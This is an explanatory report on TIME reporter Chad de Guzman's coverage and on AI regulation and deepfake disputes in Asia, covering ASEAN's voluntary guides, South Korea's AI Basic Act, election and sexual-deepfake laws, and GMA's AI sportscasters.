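# Chad de Guzman's TIME reporting on AI regulation and culture in Asia

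## Chad de Guzman's work at TIME and how to read it

Chad de Guzman is a Filipino journalist who reports for TIME from its Singapore bureau. His beat includes the Asia-Pacific region, where governments have been deciding how to handle artificial intelligence. Some have passed laws with penalties, others have published advice, and several have had to react quickly to faked images and recordings. He also covers world news that breaks overnight, which makes up much more of his recent work than AI does.

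### Some terms

Generative AI produces text, images, sound or video on request. Chatbots are the familiar example, including Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI makes and people use through the social network X. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok after authorities found people using it to make sexually explicit images without consent, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia, Indonesia first to block Musk’s Grok over AI deepfakes* (2026).

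A deepfake is realistic media made or altered with AI to show a person saying or doing something they did not. Chang (2025) describes the typical method as a "face swap", in which software takes a subject's face, expressions, movements and voice and maps them onto other material. A deepfake can also consist of audio alone.

Binding law means rules that a state can enforce with fines, orders or prison. In September 2026 a Chinese student in South Korea received 18 months in prison for making more than 1,100 sexually explicit deepfakes, as Park reported in *International student gets 18 months for creating 1,100 deepfakes of colleagues* (2026).

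Voluntary guidance is a set of published principles with no penalty for ignoring them. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has chosen this approach to AI. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that ASEAN has limited power to enforce rules across the region in any case.

### The job

De Guzman was based in Manila and then Hong Kong before he joined TIME. He was a senior digital producer at CNN Philippines, then a researcher and contributor for VICE Asia and Hong Kong News, according to *Chad de Guzman*, a profile the Hinrich Foundation published because it gave him a scholarship. He earned a master's degree in international journalism at Hong Kong Baptist University, in the class of 2020.

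His current work is broader than the title "Asia-Pacific reporter" suggests. On 10 August 2026, TIME's *Chad de Guzman* page listed 15 stories dated from 20 July to 7 August, an average of one per weekday. Twelve concern American politics, law or foreign policy, including new tariffs, mail-in ballots, birthright citizenship and a nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia. The other three cover migrants crossing into the Spanish exclave of Ceuta, the arrest of the brothers Andrew and Tristan Tate, and the decision by the K-pop group BTS not to compete for a Grammy. BTS is the only Asian subject, and none of the 15 stories is about AI.

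Three weeks in one summer, shortly before American midterm elections, is a small sample, but it gives some idea of the kind of journalism to expect. Several of the articles have explainer headlines ("Explained", "What to Know", "Why"). A reporter who files every day on the latest news will mostly tell readers what happened and who objects to it. He has little room to argue for a policy of his own, and the format doesn't call for it.

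Reporters other than de Guzman write most of TIME's regular AI coverage. In late July 2026, the bylines on TIME's *AI* page included Billy Perrigo on a dispute over open-source AI, Harry Booth on an AI "warning shot" and Simmone Shah on local opposition to data centres. A Singapore dateline isn't enough to identify de Guzman as the author, because another reporter, Koh Ewe, used to work for the magazine there, according to TIME's *Koh Ewe* page.

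### His AI articles since 2023

Two items about AI carry de Guzman's name in a library catalogue. Both come from a single magazine issue:

- **9 October 2023:** an item on the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, under the heading "Time 100/AI Innovators", TIME, pages 44–45.
- **9 October 2023:** an item on Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, in TIME's Atlantic edition, page 52.

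The Czech Academy of Sciences' library catalogue credits the Chiang item to Perrigo, Bergengruen and colleagues (2023) and the Chowdhury item to Perrigo, Campbell and colleagues (2023). Both credits include de Guzman and the same 17 co-authors: Billy Perrigo, Vera Bergengruen, Charlie Campbell, Andrew R. Chow, Alejandro de la Garza, Angela Haupt, Will Henshall, Ayesha Javed, Jeffrey Kluger, Issie Lapowsky, Kyla Mandel, Alice Park, Nik Popli, Astha Rajvanshi, Yasmeen Serhan, Simmone Shah and Justin Worland.

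Eighteen writers are too many for one page about Chowdhury. Most likely, the cataloguer attached the credits for a whole package of profiles to each item in it. If so, de Guzman wrote some part of the package, but the records don't show which part, and he may not have worked on either of these two items.

No AI article under his byline has therefore been confirmed and read in full. Searches for his name together with AI, deepfakes, ASEAN's AI guide, deepfakes on Telegram and AI news presenters found no articles beyond those listed above. His name has not yet been searched together with South Korea's AI law, election deepfakes, Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia, or the trend for AI images in the style of the Japanese animation studio Studio Ghibli. He may well have written on any of these, so the list is a minimum. This evidence is not enough to attribute to him a view on how Asian governments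 should regulate AI.

### Finding a position in a news report

It helps to separate a reporter's own claims from those of the people quoted, and then to look at the choice of subject and sources. Readers often instead treat everything in an article as the reporter's opinion, or none of it.

The October 2023 package has good examples of the difference. TIME calls Chiang "perhaps the world's most celebrated living science-fiction author" and says Chowdhury "knows the dangers of AI better than most". It attributes neither statement to a source, so both are the magazine's own judgements. But when Chiang rejects the idea that puncturing technologists' stories gives him any moral authority, he is giving his opinion of himself, and a reader who disagrees is disagreeing with him rather than with TIME.

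In ordinary news stories, the writer's own assertions tend to be factual details, such as dates, places, what a law contains and what happened the week before. The writer attributes arguments to the ministers, companies, campaigners and academics who make them. If a reporter writes that a minister said AI rules need criminal penalties, the reporter is asserting only that the minister said it.

The choice of sources and subjects is harder to interpret. Reporters who always call the same campaign group, or who cover the victims of deepfakes and never the developers of the tools, show something about what they consider important. But it takes a good number of stories to establish such a habit, because in any one story a source may have failed to call back before the deadline, or an editor may have chosen the subject. Ruairí Arrieta-Kenna, a senior editor in Singapore, oversees TIME's Asia-Pacific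 coverage, according to the National Press Foundation, so any pattern in de Guzman's subjects might partly reflect Arrieta-Kenna's choices.

### A worked example: the Marcos recording

In April 2024, a fake recording circulated in which the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., appeared to urge military action against China. TIME covered it in *Philippines Says ‘Foreign Actor’ Behind Deepfake of Marcos Urging Combat With China* (2024). The story looks very much like de Guzman's work, because it is about a deepfake in his home country and TIME tagged it "overnight", the shift mentioned in his job description.

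Andreo Calonzo, not de Guzman, reported this story for the news agency Bloomberg, and TIME republished it. The byline reads "Andreo Calonzo / Bloomberg", and TIME also tagged the story "wire", the trade's word for agency copy. The page's hidden author field contains only "TIME", so a person or program relying on it would credit the magazine's own staff. TIME had used Bloomberg for AI news from Asia before. Its *Artificial Intelligence* page from 2023 includes a June story by Zheping Huang of Bloomberg about a chatbot that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, was testing on its employees.

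With the authorship settled, the claims in the Marcos story can be sorted by who makes them.

| Claim | Who makes it |
| --- | --- |
| A "foreign actor" is likely behind the deepfake | Marcos's communications office |
| The government is investigating and will file cases | Marcos's communications office |
| The recording called for force against China | A local media report |
| Tension over the South China Sea was rising at the time | Calonzo |
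| Countries from the US to India face similar manipulation | Calonzo |

The headline's claim that a foreigner was responsible comes only from the president's office. Calonzo carefully attributes it in his opening sentence and adds that the office did not mention China when it described the recording. He quotes no forensic analysts, Chinese officials or independent researchers. The story is good evidence that the Philippine government blamed a foreign actor, but it offers little support for the accusation itself.

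The text also includes a "Read More" link to a different TIME story, about Microsoft's finding that China uses AI to spread disinformation in Asia and the United States. The communications office had not accused any country, but a reader who sees the link two paragraphs after the phrase "foreign actor" will probably think of China. Editors usually add such links when they republish agency copy, so if the link is a hint, it more likely came from TIME than from Calonzo.

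### TIME's deals with AI companies

TIME covers the AI industry and also does business with it. Axios' *Time launches new AI agent* lists OpenAI, Perplexity, ProRata.AI and Amazon among the companies the magazine has struck deals with. Another partner, Scale AI, helped build TIME's agent, which answers questions and produces summaries from about 750,000 items in the magazine's archive. It works in 13 languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi. TIME was not charging for the agent at launch, but its editor-in-chief, Sam Jacobs, told Axios that the company would like to have an enterprise technology business.

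Critics say such deals let OpenAI "pick winners" among news companies by deciding whom to pay, the Columbia Journalism Review reports. It counts TIME among the large mainstream outlets that often benefit. Pete Brown of the Tow Center, a journalism research institute, found that OpenAI had reportedly spent $300 million on such deals across the industry. Some publishers, notably the New York Times, have sued AI companies instead.

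None of this shows that the money has changed TIME's reporting, but it does give readers a reason to want a disclosure when a story concerns one of the partners. It is unknown whether de Guzman's AI stories carry one, because there is no confirmed story to check. Calonzo's article on the Marcos recording has no disclosure, but it is a poor test because it isn't about any of the companies that Axios names.

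TIME has since found another way to earn money from AI. *Time Magazine Now Running Ads Meant Specifically to Influence AI Agents* (Tangermann, 2026) reported in August, citing the trade publication Digiday, that the magazine had begun serving ads meant for AI agents, programs that read web pages on a user's behalf. The version of the Marcos story for AI agents now has a long promotional text from the Project Management Institute, a professional association, between the headline and Calonzo's byline. A 2024 story by Burga, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*, carries a similar text for an AI product from Amazon Web Services, part of one of TIME's partner companies.

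TIME labels both texts as sponsored, but a chatbot summarizing the news may mix the advertiser's claims with the reporter's. It may also drop the byline and attributions such as "according to", leaving its readers unable to tell de Guzman's reporting from Calonzo's, or either man's reporting from a press office's claims.

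## Binding law or voluntary guidance for AI in Asia

No known article by de Guzman is about general AI rules, although governments across the region he covers have argued over such rules for several years.

Singapore has no plans for a comprehensive AI law, according to MLex, a regulatory news service. It relies on guidelines and a few narrow laws, such as one against deepfakes in elections. South Korea and Vietnam, by contrast, have general AI laws, which took effect within six weeks of each other in early 2026.

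### ASEAN's two guides

ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in February 2024. The guide is mainly for companies that build or use AI and is based on seven principles. One is "human-centricity", the idea that AI should benefit society and protect vulnerable people from harm.

The most practical part is about how much to involve people in decisions, which a company should choose based on how likely a system is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. Software in an online shop can recommend products without human involvement. For a medical diagnosis, a doctor should decide and the software should only advise. For risks in between, a person can supervise the system and step in when something goes wrong.

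In January 2025 the ministers added a second guide, on generative AI. It covers risks such as confident false answers, impersonation, copyright infringement and leaks of confidential data. Its recommendations, mostly for governments, include dividing responsibility between a model's developer and the companies that build products on it, setting up ways to report incidents, and encouraging technical records of where content came from.

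In an article abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Liu on AI Governance in ASEAN* (2026), Han-Wei Liu, a law scholar at Singapore Management University, calls ASEAN's AI guides a "voluntary normative floor". Liu finds that they largely agree with the principles of bodies such as the OECD and UNESCO. Each country decides what to add, and so far Vietnam has a full statute and Thailand has a draft bill.

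A country without an AI law still has other laws that apply to AI. Feliren (2026), in *AI rules in South-east Asia*, points out that companies already face mandatory data protection and industry-specific rules. For example, a bank that feeds customers' records into a chatbot may be breaking one of these rules.

### The case for guidance

Supporters of guidance argue that ASEAN's members differ too much in law, culture and capacity for one strict code. *Beyond the Matrix*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes a range of national approaches. Singapore has a governance framework and AI Verify, a government-backed toolkit for testing AI systems. Malaysia has ethics guidelines, and the Philippines has a roadmap for using AI to help its economy. A regional code that required independent testing would suit Singapore much better than a country with few people qualified to do the tests.

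Huang and Lee (2025) add that copying the EU, China or the United States would be neither appropriate nor sufficient. They want ASEAN countries to build on the region's history of openness to innovation.

The other argument is about investment. *Governments may take a softer approach to encourage responsible AI* (Lim, 2024) reported the industry's view, from a conference in Singapore, that "overregulation will stifle AI innovation". Fortune (2024) reported that Gullnaz Baig, who runs the nonprofit Angsana Council, said at the same conference that the region's members are friendly but always check what their neighbours are doing. She thought this encouraged a healthy balance. It could also make each government reluctant to regulate first, if companies can set up in a neighbouring country instead.

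In *AI legislation taking a wrong turn in the Philippines*, Ferrer (2026) objects that the country's lawmakers are trying to regulate an AI economy it doesn't have. Its outsourcing industry, however, had 1.57 million workers as of 2023, many of them doing routine work that AI could take over. A law on how companies develop AI would do little for those workers.

The region's diversity is a strong argument against a single ASEAN code but a much weaker one against national laws. Vietnam's differences from Singapore are not a reason for Vietnam to avoid passing its own law. The investment argument does apply to national laws, but it is a prediction, and conference remarks are weak evidence for it.

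### The case for binding law

Supporters of binding law reply that AI is already causing harm. An NBR policy brief argues that ASEAN cannot be serious about human-centricity without considering enforceable rules, since people already use AI to make deepfakes during elections. The brief also concedes that ASEAN's members keep full sovereignty, which limits what the organisation can enforce.

The harms extend beyond fakes. Tupaz, Huesca and Bayongan (2026) note in *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?* that AI already influences hiring, credit scoring and public services in the Philippines. They add that enforcement of ASEAN's guidelines depends on what each member state is willing and able to do. Someone who loses a job because of a faulty screening program can point to the guidelines' principle of fairness, but that principle doesn't oblige the employer to explain or correct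 anything.

Malaysia's decision to block Grok is the best regional evidence that warnings can fail. Earlier regulatory warnings had not stopped the misuse, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies. But neither Malaysia nor Indonesia had a general AI law when it acted, so the episode supports giving regulators enforceable powers, not the stronger conclusion that every country needs an AI act.

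### What South Korea's law requires

South Korea's AI Basic Act is the best available test of binding AI law in Asia, because it has specific duties and a published schedule of penalties. The National Assembly merged 19 bills over four years to produce it, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's Evolving AI Regulations*. It passed on 26 December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* notes that legislators had already amended it by then, partly to define "training data".

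Malay Mail (2026) reported that Korean media called South Korea's AI law the world's first comprehensive one to take effect, while the science ministry called it the second to be enacted. Both descriptions are defensible because the EU passed its AI Act earlier but is phasing it in.

The Act has three sets of duties for companies:

- **Labelling.** Companies must tell users in advance that a product uses generative or high-impact AI, and must label what generative AI produces. An invisible digital watermark can be enough for a cartoon, but a realistic deepfake needs a label that people can notice. The duty falls on companies that provide AI products and services, so it doesn't cover someone who makes a fake with such a product and posts it.
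- **High-impact uses.** The Act lists ten sensitive fields, including energy, drinking water, health care and transport. Hiring and loan decisions also count. Companies must manage risks, keep a person in oversight, document their safety measures and, where technically possible, explain how the system reached its result.
- **Frontier models.** Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, monitor safety incidents and report to the ministry. This applies only if training took at least 10²⁶ calculations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

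Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reports that officials called the duties for frontier AI a world first. This is true only among individual countries, because the EU's duties for powerful models began in August 2025, with a compute threshold ten times lower.

The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,400) for a company that fails to give users advance notice, fails to appoint a required local agent, or disobeys a ministry order to stop or correct a violation. A company that neglects human oversight would therefore be fined only if it ignored such an order. The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

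A fine of 30 million won is trivial for a large company. It equals 0.003% of annual revenue for a firm that takes in 1 trillion won. The EU can fine the same firm up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or 30 billion won, for breaking its rules on high-risk systems, which is a thousand times as much.

### Which foreign firms need a local agent

The Act also applies to foreign companies that serve Korean users. A company with no address or office in South Korea must appoint a local agent if it has at least 1 trillion won in total revenue (about $680 million), 10 billion won in AI revenue (about $6.8 million), or an average of 1 million daily users in Korea. The agent is the ministry's point of contact and handles filings such as reports on safety measures.

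Three imaginary companies, none with a Korean office, show how this works:

| Company | Total revenue | AI revenue | Daily users in Korea | Agent required? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large software firm | 4 trillion won | 2 billion won | 50,000 | Yes, because of total revenue |
| Chatbot startup | 9 billion won | 9 billion won | 1.3 million | Yes, because of users |
| Translation app maker | 300 billion won | 8 billion won | 700,000 | No |

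The software firm needs an agent even though it sells hardly any AI, while the translation company, with 700,000 daily users, does not. The translation company still has to label its output, but the ministry would have to pursue it abroad to enforce that duty. A Korean startup with ten employees has the same duty and is much easier for the ministry to reach.

### Whether any model crosses the compute threshold

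On the number alone, the answer is yes. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would do 4 × 10¹⁹ calculations a second and reach 10²⁶ in about 29 days. xAI had a cluster of that size in 2024. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, took several times 10²⁶ calculations to train.

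Korean officials nevertheless said at the launch that no model, domestic or foreign, met the criteria. Besides meeting the training compute threshold, a model must use the most advanced technology and pose a broad, serious risk to life, safety or basic rights, which leaves the ministry a good deal of discretion. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so the ministry may have to ask for it or rely on outside estimates.

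### Too much law, or too little

The Standard's *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* reported on the day the Act took effect that startups worried compliance could hold them back. In a late 2025 survey by Startup Alliance, a Korean industry group, about 98% of AI startups were not ready to comply. They object less to the fines than to the vague wording, which forces a small firm to pay for legal advice or drop a feature that might be legal.

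ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from an American technology think tank, similarly criticizes the Act's broad definitions and "blunt regulatory triggers". It proposes narrowing the definition of "AI system" to systems that create new problems for regulators. That would exempt much ordinary software, though people would then argue about which problems are new.

Others object to the hurry. In Asia News Network's *Why South Korea is vying to be first to regulate AI*, an anonymous law professor in Seoul said the effort felt like "a policy race for headlines". In *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*, Mok (2026) also questioned whether going first was wise.

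Civil society groups think the Act does too little. APC (2025), a report on AI in South Korea, lists their concerns about opaque and biased systems and the misuse of AI for surveillance. Minbyun, an association of human rights lawyers, objected after the launch that the Act bans no uses of AI. The EU, by contrast, bans practices such as social scoring. Minbyun also argued that the "users" the Act protects are often the hospitals and banks that buy AI, rather than the patients and loan applicants they use it to assess.

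The government offers startups the grace period, guidance and a help desk. To those who want stronger protection, it presents the Act as a "foundation for trust" that also safeguards citizens' interests, and says it will keep clarifying the rules. Policymakers also expect early action to give Korea more influence over international standards. None of this really answers Minbyun's objection about patients and loan applicants, because clearer guidelines can't add a ban or a right to compensation that the Act lacks.

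### What the evidence can settle so far

Supporters of binding law and supporters of voluntary guidance both want less harm and a healthy local industry. They disagree on whether enforceable duties reduce harm at an acceptable cost to local firms. South Korea's experience can't settle that yet because fines cannot begin before 22 January 2027, so the first year mostly shows how companies behave when they expect enforcement later.

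The Act's costs will be hard to measure even then. South Korea said it would triple its AI spending in 2026, which could hide any investment that the Act drives away. The fines are also a poor measure of the burden on small firms, whose main expense is paperwork. If the grace period ends and the ministry issues no orders, large companies may come to treat the high-impact duties as voluntary, much like ASEAN's guides.

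Vietnam is a second test, with a similar delay. *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms* (Kashyap, 2026) reports that an association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google asked for an 18-month moratorium two days before Vietnam's law took effect on 1 March 2026. The law already gives existing systems 12 months to comply, or 18 in health care, education and finance.

Kashyap thinks such delays can be reasonable if governments attach conditions. Meanwhile, suppliers should tell customers what they need to know; banks, hospitals and ministries that use AI should keep records; and someone should be responsible when a model changes or fails. This would also help with the measurement problem, because regulators would have a record of how the systems performed before the penalties began.

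## Deepfakes and the public response to AI in Asia

No confirmed article by de Guzman is about deepfakes or AI in media, entertainment or art, so the evidence on these disputes comes from other reporters and the laws.

Several governments have passed narrow laws against particular kinds of deepfake while still debating general AI laws. Hardly anyone defends a fake that deceives voters or humiliates a classmate, so people disagree instead about how much harmless material a ban may cover, and whether courts, police or platforms should do more.

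### Election deepfakes

South Korea and Singapore ban realistic AI fakes in the run-up to elections. South Korea's legislators added their ban to the Public Official Election Act in December 2023, and Singapore's Parliament passed its ban in October 2024.

| | South Korea | Singapore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When it applies | From 90 days before the vote | From the writ that calls the election to the close of polling |
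| What it covers | AI-made sound, images or video used for campaigning and hard to tell from reality | Online election advertising that realistically shows a candidate saying or doing something they did not |
| Maximum penalty for an individual | Seven years in prison, or a fine of 50 million won (about $34,000) | 12 months in prison, a fine of S$1,000 (about $770), or both |

South Korea bans deepfakes in election campaigning during the 90 days before a vote, even if they are labelled. Before that period, campaigners may use them with a label. The ban applies to anyone who makes or posts the deepfake, unlike the labelling duties in the AI Basic Act. Singapore puts more of the pressure on platforms, and a social media company that ignores an order to deal with a fake can be fined up to S$1 million.

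Singapore first used its ban in the 2025 general election, from 15 April to 3 May. The ban lasted 19 days, about a fifth of the South Korean period. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, said a 90-day rule would not fit Singapore because the country doesn't fix its election dates in advance. The prime minister can call a vote at a few weeks' notice, so most of the 90 days would pass before anyone knew they had begun.

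South Korea ran into this problem in the same year. Its presidential elections normally follow a fixed schedule, but the Constitutional Court removed President Yoon Suk Yeol on 4 April 2025, and the country voted for his successor on 3 June. Ninety days before 3 June is 5 March, a month before anyone knew there would be an election. Singapore's rule avoids this problem but misses any fake that does its damage in the week before the writ is issued.

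Neither ban requires proof that a fake did any harm, which makes both quick to apply. An official can act against a realistic clip of a candidate saying something she never said without estimating how many votes it might move. Singapore's 2025 election campaign lasted nine days, and a proper inquiry into harm could easily have taken longer. The official still has to know that the clip is fake, but the candidate can sign a declaration saying so, and risks a fine or the loss of the seat for lying.

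A simple rule is also arguably fairer, because it gives officials less room to favour anyone. If they had to judge harm, they would have to decide, in the last days of a campaign in which their own government was running, which falsehoods about politicians matter.

But a rule this simple also bans harmless material. In South Korea's 2022 presidential race, Yoon's own campaign used "AI Yoon", an openly artificial likeness of him that answered voters' questions. A campaign that did this now in the last 90 days before an election would risk prosecution, even if the candidate had agreed to it and voters knew the likeness was artificial. Singapore's ban also covers both flattering and hostile fakes.

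Under Singapore's older law against online falsehoods, known as POFMA, a minister can act only against a false statement of fact, and only if acting is in the public interest. The election ban has no public-interest condition, so nobody has to weigh the harm in a clip against the freedom to publish it.

Of the two, Singapore's ban is easier to defend. Dropping the harm test for 19 days, and only for fakes of candidates, is a fairly small restriction on speech, much smaller than dropping it for 90 days with a possible seven-year sentence. Cartoons and obvious jokes should be safe in both countries because they aren't realistic, but political satirists may not want to risk several years in prison over how realistic a court finds their work.

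It is also unclear how much the longer ban achieves. The Kathmandu Post's *Deepfakes cast shadow over South Korea’s presidential election* (2025), a story from the Korea Herald, described TikTok and X as "saturated" with satirical and deceptive deepfakes seven weeks before the vote. The targets included the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, and two ruling party politicians, Han Dong-hoon and Ahn Cheol-soo. The threat of prison clearly did not keep deepfakes off the big platforms, though some of the satire may have been legal and there might have been even more fakes without the ban.

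Election bans also don't apply for most of the year, and Singapore's protects only candidates. The fake recording of President Marcos appeared more than a year before the next national vote in the Philippines, so neither country's ban would have applied to it.

### Sexual deepfakes in South Korea

South Korea already had a criminal law against sexual deepfakes when they became a national scandal in 2024, but most people charged with deepfake crimes stayed out of prison. A lawmaker's office reviewed district court rulings on the 87 people indicted for these crimes since 2021, and the Associated Press reported the results in October 2024, in a story The Star ran as *In South Korea, deepfake porn wrecks women’s lives and deepens gender conflict* (2024). Fewer than a third of the defendants went to prison, and nearly 60% received suspended terms, fines or not-guilty verdicts.

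That 60% includes acquittals, so it doesn't measure leniency alone. But the story also reported that judges tended to reduce sentences for people who repented or had no earlier convictions. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) described similar leniency across digital sex crimes in general, with most of those convicted getting a fine, a suspended sentence or both.

South Korea has since tightened its law. In September 2024 the National Assembly made it a crime to buy, save or watch sexually explicit deepfakes, with up to three years in prison or a fine of about $22,600, according to CBS News' *South Korea set to criminalize possessing or watching sexually explicit deepfake videos*. Previously, making such material was a crime only if the maker intended to distribute it, so people could defend themselves by claiming they had made it for their own use. Legislators also raised the maximum sentence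 for making or distributing it from five years to seven, Courthouse News reported.

A government task force wanted to go further. Its plans, also in Courthouse News, included:

- undercover online investigations when the victims are adults, which the law then allowed only for minors
- confiscating the profits of deepfake pornography businesses
- fining social media platforms more aggressively when they fail to stop illegal content
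- more staff to monitor the platforms, for a total of 26

The latest count of sentences found is from 2024, so it's hard to say whether judges have become stricter since then. The Chinese student sentenced in September 2026 did go to prison, but one case can't show a trend, and his 18-month term was about a fifth of the current seven-year maximum.

Gaps in the law are part of the problem, and the 2024 changes closed the obvious ones. But gaps can't explain what happened to the 87 defendants, because prosecutors had already charged them with an offence that carried up to five years in prison. Raising the maximum to seven years doesn't oblige judges to imprison anyone. South Korean courts can suspend prison terms of three years or less, and they can still choose a term that short.

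Experts warned that the new ban on watching deepfakes would be hard to enforce, according to GZERO Media's *South Korea banned deepfakes. Is that a realistic solution for the US?*. Someone who watches a clip in a private chat and saves nothing leaves little evidence unless police get hold of the phone or the platform hands over its records. The ban may still discourage some viewers, and it lets police charge people they find with a collection.

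Lenient sentencing best explains the low rate of imprisonment. Leniency for repentance and a clean record sounds reasonable in a single case, but it becomes close to a general exemption when most offenders are young and have never been in court. Of the 506 suspects police had detained in 2024 by the time of the Courthouse News report, 411 (81%) were aged 10 to 19.

The suspects' ages also make the court figures harder to judge. South Korea doesn't hold children under 14 criminally responsible, and older teenagers can go to a family court. Few people would want prison to be the normal outcome for a 15-year-old, even for a crime this cruel. If many of the 87 were teenagers, ordinary juvenile justice may explain some of what looks like indifference to women.

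Activists think the indifference is real and encourages the crime. ReSET, a group that monitors digital sex crimes, told the Associated Press that more boys consume deepfake pornography for fun because authorities ignored women who demanded tougher punishment. Yoon, then president, also rejected the idea that the fakes were "a simple prank" when he ordered a police crackdown in August 2024. Visible punishment could plausibly deter teenagers, though it needn't mean prison. Expecting the police to identify him within a week would probably give a boy more reason to stop than hearing that the maximum sentence is now seven years.

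Platforms seem to be a bigger problem than the courts when it comes to the amount of abuse, since few offenders reach a courtroom. South Korea had no official records of how much sexual deepfake material was online, but ReSET found more than 4,000 sexually exploitative images, videos and other items in one chatroom picked at random. Prosecutors had indicted 87 people in over three years. Those figures count different things, but imprisoning all 87 would still have addressed only a small part of the problem.

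Lilian Coral of New America, an American think tank, made a similar point to Newsweek. New America's *South Korea Gripped by Deepfake Porn Sex Crime Crisis* (2024) quotes her as saying that, even with laws in place, the platforms that spread deepfakes need to act, and the public has to push them. Her example was Taylor Swift, whose fans flooded X with other posts to bury fake images of her and drew enough attention to force companies to respond. A schoolgirl whose classmate has made a fake of her doesn't have Swift's following, so she depends on the platform already having a decent process for handling such images.

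Safeguards against deepfakes often rely on users reporting images after the fact, as Malaysia's largely did before it blocked Grok, according to RSIS. By then, other people have seen the image and may have copied it. Victims interviewed for Monash Lens' *The paradox of digital safety* describe a constant fear that a former partner could recreate or circulate sexual images of them, and removing one copy does little to address that fear. Blocking Grok, as Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily did, can stop people from making new images with it, but doesn't help with images already in private chats or with the many other programs that can make them.

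South Korea's harsher penalties are therefore worth having, but the proposals for undercover work and platform fines seem more likely to reduce the number of women targeted by deepfakes. Police can't charge a person they can't identify, and an anonymous chat account protects an offender from prison much more than a lenient judge does.

### GMA's AI sportscasters

In September 2023, the Philippine broadcaster GMA Network introduced Maia and Marco, two AI-generated sportscasters. People were upset, mostly about the effect on work, although GMA had broken no law and wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

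GMA, the country's largest television network, launched the pair for the 99th season of the National Collegiate Athletic Association, the Philippines' oldest college league. According to FutureCIO, the network made them with image generation, synthetic speech and face animation software. GMA announced that they would deliver news of the league and of Filipino athletes on its social media accounts.

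The Varsitarian, a student newspaper in Manila, reported that the announcement drew more than 70,000 "sad" reactions and 20,000 "angry" ones on Facebook. Viewers felt that the network was depriving journalism and communication students of a way into broadcasting. The count doesn't measure public opinion, because reacting takes no effort and people who didn't care had no reason to react. It does suggest what kind of objection people had. Sad reactions outnumbered angry ones by more than three to one, and since this was publicity material, people were reacting to the idea rather than to a poor performance.

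GMA's main defence, reported by PhilSTAR Life, came from Oliver Amoroso, a senior vice president, who said the presenters were there "to complement, not replace, the human aspect of our coverage". In *GMA says first AI sportscasters not replacing journalists* (2023), the network said its sports news producers would still manage the information that Maia and Marco presented. Aileen Rae Perez, who ran social media for its current affairs programmes, argued that GMA needed to learn because creators who were better at using AI were challenging traditional media.

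Sports journalists worried that the coverage would become dull. Dancel (2023) reported in *AI sportscasters claim place in Philippine sports* that critics said the presenters lacked "soul". A veteran commentator quoted by PhilSTAR Life accepted that they might have some novelty appeal, but called the human element "non-negotiable". Sports journalists also worried about jobs. FutureCIO reported that the journalists' union objected at a time when pay in the profession had stagnated. Rachel Khan, who teaches journalism at the University of the Philippines, dismissed the whole thing as a "gimmick".

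The complaint about feeling was a fair description of the technology in 2023. Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2023) found the bilingual presentation slightly robotic and noted that online critics had mocked the pair's "dead eyes". But the complaint is a weak basis for opposing AI presenters in general, because software improves. Most of the people who clicked on the sad face would probably still object to a Maia with more lifelike eyes.

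The argument about jobs doesn't depend on how good the presenters are, and GMA answered only part of it. The network promised that AI could never replace its "seasoned broadcasters and colleagues", who already work there. But students were worried about jobs they didn't have yet, and a network might give a beginner work like reading short sports updates for social media. GMA could keep its promise and still hire fewer new people. The network's statements and the Facebook reactions can't show whether it hired fewer.

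Accounts differ on whether the presenters made their debut. Hawaiʻi Public Radio reported that GMA showed them in a 40-second video at halftime of a basketball game on Sunday 24 September. The Post's *GMA Network's (creepy) AI sportscasters miss their debut* reported that they missed the opening that day, when the network announced a team of human courtside reporters instead. Both could be true if the pair appeared in a recorded clip and people did the live reporting. It is unclear what became of Maia and Marco after that, so there is no good evidence on whether GMA gave in to the backlash, lost interest or quietly continued the experiment.
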